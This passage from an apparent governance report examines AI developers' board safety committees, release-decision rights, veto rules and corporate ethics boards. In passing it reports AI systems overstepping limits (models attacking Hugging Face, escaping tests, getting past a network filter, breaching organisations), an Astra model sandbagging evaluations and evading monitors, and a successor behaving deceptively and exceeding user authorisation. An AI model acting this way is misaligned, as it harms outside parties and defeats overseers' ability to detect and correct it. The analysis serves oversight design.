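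Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told LAist that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal. That role is clearest for releases, which the memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside the company, so a power to halt only releases would have come too late. The contractual approval right might cover such tests, depending on how the contract defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution.

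#### Whether the committee has used its power

The best available evidence is Kolter's sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for information or data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field, covering the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

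This is much stronger evidence than a press release, because a false statement would expose Kolter to prosecution. The committee has quite likely changed the release dates of some models. How much that mattered is unclear, because the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the company fixed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, that the delays caused them little trouble, or that they would have waited anyway.

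There is no public record of the committee using this power against strong opposition. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision is not in itself evidence that the committee forced it.

Events in the months before the Hugging Face attack suggest that the committee, or at least the information it received, was inadequate. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, the reporting system missed the kind of event it should catch; otherwise, the committee needs to explain why testing resumed. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the attack.

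The committee may also lack resources. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, while the committee consists of part-time directors. The memorandum requires the commercial company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his whole view. But a chair who saw the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants would be unlikely to ask for the staff the committee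 needs.

### Anthropic and the larger companies

According to KSL, the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is part of Anthropic's management. Narasimhan has useful experience for this job because he runs a company that must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man has made a career in AI research.

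The voting rule matters even more here than at OpenAI because the committee has only two members. If the committee must approve a release, either member can block it alone, but if it must vote to stop one, both must agree. It is unclear which rule applies, if either does, and Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic's prospectus does not make it immediately clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. The committee may well have strong powers, but there is no public record of it using them. Two people can at least meet quickly, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle replace a director it had chosen if he stopped paying attention.

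Larger companies tend to add AI to the many subjects an existing committee covers. Microsoft assigns responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The audit and compliance committee of Alphabet, Google's parent, reviews major risks in general, including data privacy and security. Directors on such committees may know the company's ordinary risks well, but they have little time to examine a single model. xAI, which was private until SpaceX absorbed it, is not known to have had a board safety committee.

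Meta's 2019 settlement of a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to pay $5 billion and create a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and only a supermajority could remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg could not dismiss one on his own. An AI developer could voluntarily give its safety committee the same protection, though careless or obstructive members would also be harder to remove.

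### Expertise, independence and secrecy

People who understand frontier models well enough to challenge a test result have usually worked for a developer, advised one or competed with one. Kolter comes closest to being an outsider. OpenAI introduced him in 2024 as a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety and how well machine learning models withstand attacks. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop its method for training models on human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He could recognise a weak safety argument that a retired general or a chief executive from another industry might accept. But he will also judge former colleagues and methods that grew partly out of his own work.

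Christiano's views make him unlikely to approve decisions without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he called these numbers subjective. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

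Appointing Christiano gave OpenAI's committee one of the field's leading specialists, but the government lost his help in evaluating every developer's models. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Because there are so few specialists like him, requiring every safety committee to include one could make this loss of government expertise worse.

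Kolter and Christiano sit only on the nonprofit's board. If the other three members still sit on both boards, directors with two seats can outvote them. Directors with two seats hear about planned launches early and can raise doubts before the company has promised anything to customers. But on the commercial board they spend much of their time on growth, and it is hard to stop thinking about revenue in the next meeting. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that buy from OpenAI. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on directors' duties, which the commercial company's own compliance chief gives with outside lawyers. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions should help more, though nobody can observe what a director is actually considering.

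Kolter has no seat on the commercial board and risks being left out, so the memorandum lets him attend all its meetings and receive whatever safety information it gets. These rights won't keep him informed if managers tell the board nothing, so he still needs people inside the company who will call him directly.

Outsiders have no such access, and they know about the two formal requests only because a lawyer asked about them in Musk's lawsuit. Some of the secrecy is justified. A report on why a committee delayed a model might describe a weakness that attackers could use, and directors may speak less freely if they expect their words to appear in a lawsuit. But OpenAI could publish the committee's mandate now, and the number and length of its delays once the models are released, without helping attackers.

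Christiano, a researcher, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet apply that standard to the committee he has joined, and he can do only a little to help them, because directors must normally keep board business confidential. He is now one of the few people who know about OpenAI's safety decisions, but he has lost some of his freedom to discuss and criticise them in public.

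## Deciding who may approve, delay or stop a training run or release

By the time a board committee considers a model, the company's staff have usually tested it, argued about its safeguards and planned a launch date. The company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, determines who settles those arguments. Under such a policy, a person or group may recommend a decision, make it, be told about it or override it. Someone who can only recommend or be told cannot stop a launch that the chief executive wants, although companies tend to call all four roles oversight.

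### How three developers assign the roles

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, with some security controls earlier. A model that reaches "Critical" needs adequate safeguards during development too. A release goes through these steps:

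1. Staff run automated tests of the model's capabilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
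4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive decides how much weight to give the group's advice. The chief executive or the delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI had a sensible reason for that clause, since a group that could stall forever would in effect have a veto. But the clause also lets a chief executive who expects unwelcome advice act before receiving it.

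The group has more influence over how the company classifies a model. It approves the company's accounts of how each harm could occur and decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework. A chief executive would find it awkward to ignore a finding of "Critical", because it triggers a rule to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Changing the framework itself is easier, because the chief executive makes the final decision on amendments, as with releases.

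Reviewing a decision also gives a board less control than having to approve it. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, a committee of the company's board reviewed the launch criteria and test results for its 2024 model o1. But under OpenAI's framework, a launch goes ahead unless the committee or the board intervenes.

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI may not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it must document why it considers a risk acceptable. The policy refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for who makes release decisions. But it makes quiet amendments harder, because OpenAI must present material changes to the Safety and Security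 Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish them with reasons within 30 days.

#### Anthropic

Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards were good enough for training or release to continue. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, but it appears to have left these decisions with the same two officers.

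The trust learns about important decisions, and the board consults it before changing the policy, but the trust has no vote on a release and can act only through the directors it chooses. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, are both co-founders of Anthropic. Both must look at the evidence, rather than just one of them, but they have worked together for years and both have a say over the founders' controlling share.

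#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, requires staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company makes the model generally available only after an appropriate governance body has accepted the case. The framework names three such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

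A committee would be harder for a manager to pressure than one person. But the council members work for Google, and the framework does not specify which council decides in a given case, what happens if two councils disagree, or whether a senior executive may overrule them.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff who write the safety case |
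| Decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Hears about it | Board committee, and employees who ask for a summary | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear |
| Can override | The board, and for releases its safety committee | The board, under its general powers | Google's management and Alphabet's board, under their general powers |

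### How many people should hold a veto

A company that lets several people block a release must decide how many of them have to object. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this kind of choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by comparing hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with organisations where any one unit can approve it. Hierarchies let through fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

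A small example shows how the trade-off works for AI models. All its inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates. Suppose that three reviewers judge every release independently. Each catches 60% of the dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. If any one of them may veto a release, a model goes out only when all three pass it. The shares of dangerous and safe releases that they block are

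$$1-0.4^3=0.936 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.9^3=0.271.$$

If it takes a majority to block, at least two reviewers must object, and the shares are

$$3(0.6^2)(0.4)+0.6^3=0.648 \quad\text{and}\quad 3(0.1^2)(0.9)+0.1^3=0.028.$$

For 1,000 releases, 50 of them dangerous, the average results are:

| Rule | Dangerous releases caught | Dangerous releases missed | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30 | 20 | 95 |
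| Any one of three may veto | 46.8 | 3.2 | 257.5 |
| Majority of three | 32.4 | 17.6 | 26.6 |

The single veto catches 14.4 more dangerous releases than the majority rule, but it also blocks about 231 more safe ones. It is the better rule only if a missed danger costs more than

$$\frac{950\times(0.271-0.028)}{50\times(0.936-0.648)}=\frac{230.85}{14.4}\approx 16$$

times as much as a wrongly blocked release. If a wrongly blocked release costs $500 million, the figure used earlier for a two-month delay, a missed danger would have to cost more than about $8 billion on average. The disasters in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are far larger than that. If just one missed danger in 25 led to a $200 billion disaster, the average would already be $8 billion.

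A company could therefore reasonably use the single veto for models that might cause a catastrophe and a majority vote for routine updates. The choice also depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 5 releases in 1,000 were dangerous, the single veto would be justified only if releasing a dangerous model were at least about 168 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. If 200 in 1,000 were dangerous, it would need to be only 3.4 times as harmful.

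Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If all three read the same test report and reach the same conclusion, they catch 60% of the dangerous releases and block 10% of the safe ones, whatever the voting rule. The 20 dangerous models they miss now have three approvals each, which may look reassuring. If the reviewers share a verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, the single veto catches only 7.2 more dangerous releases than the majority rule. Both this gain and the number of extra safe releases blocked are half what they would be if the reviewers always judged independently, so the break-even ratio stays at 16 but the choice of rule matters less.

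A company can make its reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence. One could run separate tests, another study how the model behaved in internal use, and a third hire an outside laboratory. But a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test might fool all of them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

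The calculation also leaves out the possibility that managers might resubmit a blocked model unchanged. If the reviewers judged it afresh each time, a dangerous model would get past the single veto within three attempts 18% of the time, compared with 6.4% on the first attempt. Under the majority rule, it would get through within three attempts 73% of the time. A veto therefore needs a rule requiring managers to show what they have changed before they resubmit a model.

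Managers might also pressure the reviewers, especially when any one of them can block a launch alone. If the pressure cut each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 30%, the single veto would catch 65.7% of dangerous releases, barely more than majority rule would catch with reviewers under no pressure.

### Who made the decisions in practice

#### The GPT-4 test in India

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was responsible for reviewing powerful models before their public release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. A former OpenAI researcher described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that it had included an early version of GPT-4.

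Nobody has publicly identified the manager who allowed the test, or explained whether that person ignored the rule, misunderstood it or thought a small trial did not count. In any case, management made the decision without the review body. By the researcher's account, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the test. The case is good evidence that a company can skip a required approval, but weaker evidence of how often that happens, because most such cases would never become public.

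#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. It withdrew that unconditional promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Semafor reported the same month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

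Anthropic thus amended the policy because its view of the competition had changed, not because of a test result or an accident. The board was probably involved, because the policy required it to approve amendments after consulting the trust. There is little public record of what the trustees advised. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority of the board until two months later, so they could not have blocked the change on their own.

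Anthropic's argument has some force, but the new condition removes the duty to pause when competition is closest, just when managers are most tempted to cut corners. It also weakens the position of employees who want to stop, because they could previously point to a promise but now must also win an argument about how far ahead the company is.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a milder exception for competition. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. But it must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would increase, though outsiders can see whether it has announced a change.

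#### The pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI's first pause involved a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, staff noticed failures that tests had not caught, and OpenAI cut off access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company later used what it learned to build new tests and add monitoring.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on work that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It then allowed that work to resume case by case under tighter controls.

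On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days after restarting that run, OpenAI formally classified Astra as "Critical" and judged its safeguards adequate for release, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

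It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI did because of its framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the "Critical" threshold. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack on Hugging Face, although it listed the attack as one of two developments behind the slowdown. OpenAI might have paused even without a framework, because it had just attacked another company by accident.

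It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for a halt to "further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard, yet some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the required safeguards, but it decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, so outsiders have little basis for checking that claim. It could also argue that the rule did not apply until it had confirmed the classification in September. That argument is weak, since its other framework describes treating models as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out.

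**None of OpenAI's three posts on Astra and the pause names the person or body that made the decision.** They refer only to "we". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, the managers who explained the decisions to reporters were Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, but Axios reported that it did so voluntarily, so the government does not seem to have made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee may have pressed for the pauses in private. Without a record of that, the pauses are evidence that OpenAI's management will accept "great cost and delays" for safety, but only weak evidence that its governance bodies made it do so.

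Former OpenAI director Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that what matters is whether developers take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, by choice or because they have to. Axios added that nothing guarantees they will. It also reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or mission work had recently left. A framework that relies on advisers to the chief executive is weaker when those advisers change often, because new advisers have had less time to build the standing to say no.

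OpenAI paused again in late September. It stopped a training run in which an agent had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, then suspended most other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India linked the wider pause to that event, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Again, no public account identifies who decided.

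Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month before that post, it had revealed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. That is the most likely reason for the pause, but the public record does not show whether Amodei, Kaplan, the board or a research manager ordered it, or whether anyone told the trust beforehand.

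#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It also gave up less easily, which was an improvement. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its instructions.

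The trigger here is clearer than for the August pauses because Jain named the test results that fell short, but it is no clearer who made the decision. Jain is a manager, and the published statements do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee. Jain also referred to the company's general standard for safety and alignment rather than a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so it is unclear whether the framework's formal steps played any part.

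According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI also did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, although most of its recent incidents had happened in internal evaluations.

Zico Kolter's testimony about his committee's two formal requests is still the strongest evidence that a governance body delayed an OpenAI model. The testimony predates all of OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026.

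### Defaults, deadlines and written reasons

Decision rights matter most when people disagree, run out of time or fail to respond, so a framework should specify what happens in those cases. The most important choice is the default, which can be either to release a model unless somebody blocks it or to hold it until somebody approves.

The India test shows that a hold may exist only in a written policy. Microsoft could run the test because its engineers were able to send users to the model without the board's approval. A company can make the rule harder to break by having its software block users' requests to any model that lacks a recorded approval. The company should tell the board whenever someone bypasses this block in an emergency.

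OpenAI's *Safety overview* now lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the safeguards for Astra and similar models. A power to stop only releases does not cover internal use, and this safeguard closes part of that gap. The document does not identify who may waive the evaluation or judge a borderline result.

A training run needs a different default, because nobody can approve every step of a process that lasts for weeks. OpenAI's answer is to let the work continue until a monitoring system raises an alarm, then put the burden of proof on those who want to carry on:

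1. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system picking up a problem.
2. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

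This is the opposite of what OpenAI's responders did in June, when they saw suspicious activity and advised that stopping it was not required. It also lets people who are awake and looking at the evidence order a stop without waiting for the chief executive or a committee.

The rule still has weaknesses. "Expected to" is weaker than "must", and a team may hesitate to stop an expensive run overnight. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so managers have a reason to cut it back. The rule also works only if an alarm sounds, and OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

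OpenAI has published much less about who may restart a run than about who should stop one. A sensible arrangement would make stopping a run easier than restarting it. For example, any of the paged teams could pause a run alone, but resuming it would need the agreement of someone outside the team that owns it. Otherwise the research team could end most pauses within the hour. Under this rule, false alarms would interrupt training for longer, but a company can recover from a day's lost training more easily than from an attack on another firm.

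Deadlines stop reviewers from killing a project by never finishing their review. Their effect on safety depends on what happens when time runs out. If silence counts as approval, managers can submit a complicated model just before a holiday and wait for the deadline to pass. If it counts as refusal, a reviewer can block a launch without defending the decision. OpenAI's clause against filibusters avoids the problem, but only by removing the Safety Advisory Group's power to delay.

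A better compromise would send overdue cases to the board's safety committee rather than the executive who wants the launch. The reviewers might have ten working days to decide, with one extension if they explain in writing what evidence they are missing. Managers would then gain little by withholding information, since that would only send the case to a body they do not control. A committee of part-time directors could handle a few such cases a year, but not every routine update.

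An executive who overrules the reviewers should also have to write down why. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and to publish the company's reasons for major releases. It does not separately require the chief executive to explain why a recommendation was rejected, so the published reasons for a launch may omit that the group advised against it.

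When an executive overrides the reviewers, a short note could record what they recommended, which evidence the executive weighed differently, what risk the executive was accepting, and what new finding would change the decision. The note should reach the board's committee early enough before the launch for directors to act on it. Directors would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned them, so their duty to monitor gives them a personal reason to read it. Internal auditors could later compare the notes with the release log to check whether anyone had skipped a step.

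Written reasons can end up in a lawsuit, so lawyers may encourage executives to write something bland, and reviewers may soften their objections in conversation so that no formal override occurs. A company can partly prevent this by having reviewers submit their recommendation in writing before they discuss it with the executive. That would not protect a reviewer who fears for their job, which is a particular problem at OpenAI, where the person who may overrule the advisers also decides whether to reappoint them each year.

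## Setting up an AI ethics board that affects decisions

Reviewers can object more freely when their jobs do not depend on the person whose plans they review. An AI ethics board can give them that freedom, especially if most of its members earn their living outside the company. But company law gives such a board no powers of its own. Whoever sets it up has to choose its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making rules and resources, and a bad choice on any of these can make the board useless.

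Microsoft, Meta, Google and Axon, a police equipment maker, have all set up ethics boards, and enough is public about the boards to see where each design worked or failed. They dealt with face recognition, stun guns and social media posts, not with models that might cause a catastrophe, so their history is better evidence of how companies treat their advisers than of how well advisers would judge a frontier model.

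### Responsibilities

An ethics board can advise the company's leaders on strategy, such as research priorities, military partnerships or new investors. These decisions have the largest consequences, but leaders can easily ignore the advice because outsiders can rarely tell whether it made a difference. A board that reviews individual projects or releases can object at a definite point, but it needs much more time and technical knowledge, and it usually sees a project only after the company has spent money on it. A board can also interpret the company's ethical principles, since a principle such as "be socially beneficial" rules out very little until somebody applies it to a case.

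Microsoft's Aether Committee (short for AI and ethics in engineering and research) has done some of each. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016 and filled it with experts from across the company. According to *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website, a working group proposed in 2017 that a product should go through a special review before deployment if its use or misuse had a significant probability of:

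- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
- seriously affecting someone's legal position or opportunities, such as their access to credit, housing or work
- restricting someone's human rights.

In April 2018, GeekWire reported, Horvitz told a conference that the committee had "teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off". Other customers had to accept written limits, such as a ban on using the technology for face recognition. When GeekWire asked for details, Microsoft sent a general statement about responsible AI.

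The only evidence for these refusals is Horvitz's description of his own committee, and Microsoft has not named the customers or the amounts. He probably did not invent the refusals, since colleagues could have contradicted him. But "significant" could mean one contract or fifty, and Microsoft might have dropped some of the sales even without the committee, to protect its reputation.

The committee could affect sales because of how it was designed. The criteria required product teams to send it sensitive cases, so its members did not have to rely on chance to learn of a questionable deal. The working group passed difficult cases to the full committee, which took unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leaders.

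In 2019 Microsoft moved these reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI, a permanent team that Aether had helped to create. The move made the reviews more regular but took away Aether's most direct influence over business decisions. Aether now mainly gives advice, and it has organised studies of new technology, including GPT-4 months before its general release. Early study does not guarantee that managers will wait for permission, as Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India showed.

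A frontier developer could not simply copy Microsoft's criteria, because they depend on a "significant probability" of harm. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people might not qualify for review, although the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. Managers who want to avoid a review can also argue that the probability is low. They would find it harder to dispute triggers such as a training run above a certain size, a test that gives a model internet access, or a sale to a military customer.

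### Legal form

A company can build an ethics board from its own employees. They hear about projects early and know whom to ask, but management can reassign or dismiss them. They have no better protection than Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had as co-leads of Google's ethical AI research team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a critical research paper; she said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

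An external board is a separate organisation that works under contract. It is harder to intimidate than an internal board, and it could serve several developers and build up more expertise than any one of them would pay for. But it learns about projects later, and few companies want to give outsiders enforceable rights.

Meta went further than most when it created the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Dawn describes the board's members as including academics, media veterans and civil society figures. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, whose trustees it appointed, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the members. Meta therefore does not pay the members directly and cannot take back money it has already given.

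The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding unless carrying them out could break the law, according to the board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Its recommendations on Meta's general rules are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which the Oversight Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a Scottish politician appearing to make a statement about refugees. Meta had left it up partly because none of the organisations it trusts to flag problems had reported it. After the ruling, Meta said it would remove the video. The Board also judged Meta's rules fundamentally inadequate for the spread of AI-generated content, but on that point it could only make recommendations.

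The Oversight Board uses its binding power in very few cases. In 2024, users and Meta submitted 558,235 cases, and the board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 submissions.

Even when a contract makes a board's decisions "binding", the board usually can't force the company to comply. If Meta refused to remove a post, the normal remedy for breach of contract would be compensation, and the Oversight Board would struggle to show that the post had cost it any money. Meta has other reasons to comply, since removing one video would barely affect its business and the public would notice a refusal.

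An AI developer would have much more reason to resist a ruling that delayed a $500 million launch. The ruling would also have to come before the launch, because nobody can recall an openly released model once people have copied it. A stronger design would write the ethics board's right to approve certain releases into the company's charter, which Delaware law may allow. No well-known example of this exists, probably because it would give outsiders a veto.

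### Membership

The company's directors can choose the first members themselves or ask a separate committee to search for them. A search takes longer, but it gives the company a chance to hear objections before it announces any names. If members then choose their own successors, the board is harder for the company to steer. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A safe rule would allow removal only for misconduct and by a large majority, so that nobody loses a seat because of an unwelcome opinion.

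Google's attempt to set up an ethics board started badly. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who would discuss hard cases under its AI principles, such as face recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) introduced the members and promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. The members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US diplomat and several computer scientists.

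Two appointments drew objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that built autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google's employees had already protested against supplying AI for military drone images, as MIT Technology Review noted. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, drew more anger because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition to remove her. One member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned.

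On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council before it had met. Time quoted Google as saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment", an explanation Google also added to the top of its original blog post.

Better vetting might have prevented this. Google's AI principles had come out of an employee revolt over military work, so the company had good reason to consult employees before appointing members. But consulting them could give them a veto over anyone whose politics they dislike, and a board with no conservatives would have less credibility with a large part of the public.

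The Oversight Board's experience suggests that a politically mixed body can work if its members can disagree openly. In April 2025 it ruled on 11 cases about subjects such as transgender rights, migration and riots in the UK. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* reports that members split on six of the posts, with the minority's reasons published, and agreed unanimously on the three riot posts. Google's council had no comparable procedure. Perhaps more importantly, it had no contract or funds of its own, so Google could easily end it.

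### Decision-making

Most ethics boards vote, and small procedural rules can decide whether the vote matters. If only the company can call a meeting, for instance, it can avoid an objection by not calling one. But the main choice is what the company must do with the result. It can promise to obey the board, to respond to it, or, as Axon did, only to consult it.

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, and its ethics board influenced the company's decisions for several years. The board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon left the technology out of its products. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The members had an interest in presenting their work as worthwhile, but they were resigning in protest and had little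 reason to flatter Axon.

In May 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered the company's proposal for a small pilot study of a drone-mounted Taser, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* gives the majority's reasons: police had misused Tasers on children and restrained people, studies conflicted on whether Tasers reduce the use of force, and some police agencies did not enforce their own rules. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also worked out safeguards, such as a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement for legislators' approval.

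On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never assessed that use. Its members had pleaded with the company to hold back, but it went ahead without the consultation it had promised.

Nine members resigned on 6 June, a large majority of the board by any of the reported counts. Their report puts the board's size at 12, which fits the 8–4 vote. *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans* (Henriquez, 2022) gives 13, and another account gives 11.

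Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Axon then halted the project. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called it unfortunate that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. The resignations and public criticism stopped the project, at least for a while, after the vote had failed to do so. But members can resign only once, and too few remained to repeat the threat. The Markup (2023) reported that Axon was soon promoting armed drones again and later bought a maker of military drones.

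A firmer duty to consult might have helped without giving the board a veto. For example, Axon could have agreed to give the board 14 days to publish its opinion before announcing a new type of weapon. This would have delayed the announcement by two weeks, and the public would have learned of the objections before the company publicly committed to the plan. A frontier developer could make the same promise for a new model, with an exception for urgent security fixes and the right to remove details from the opinion that would help attackers.

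#### How much of the Oversight Board's advice Meta follows

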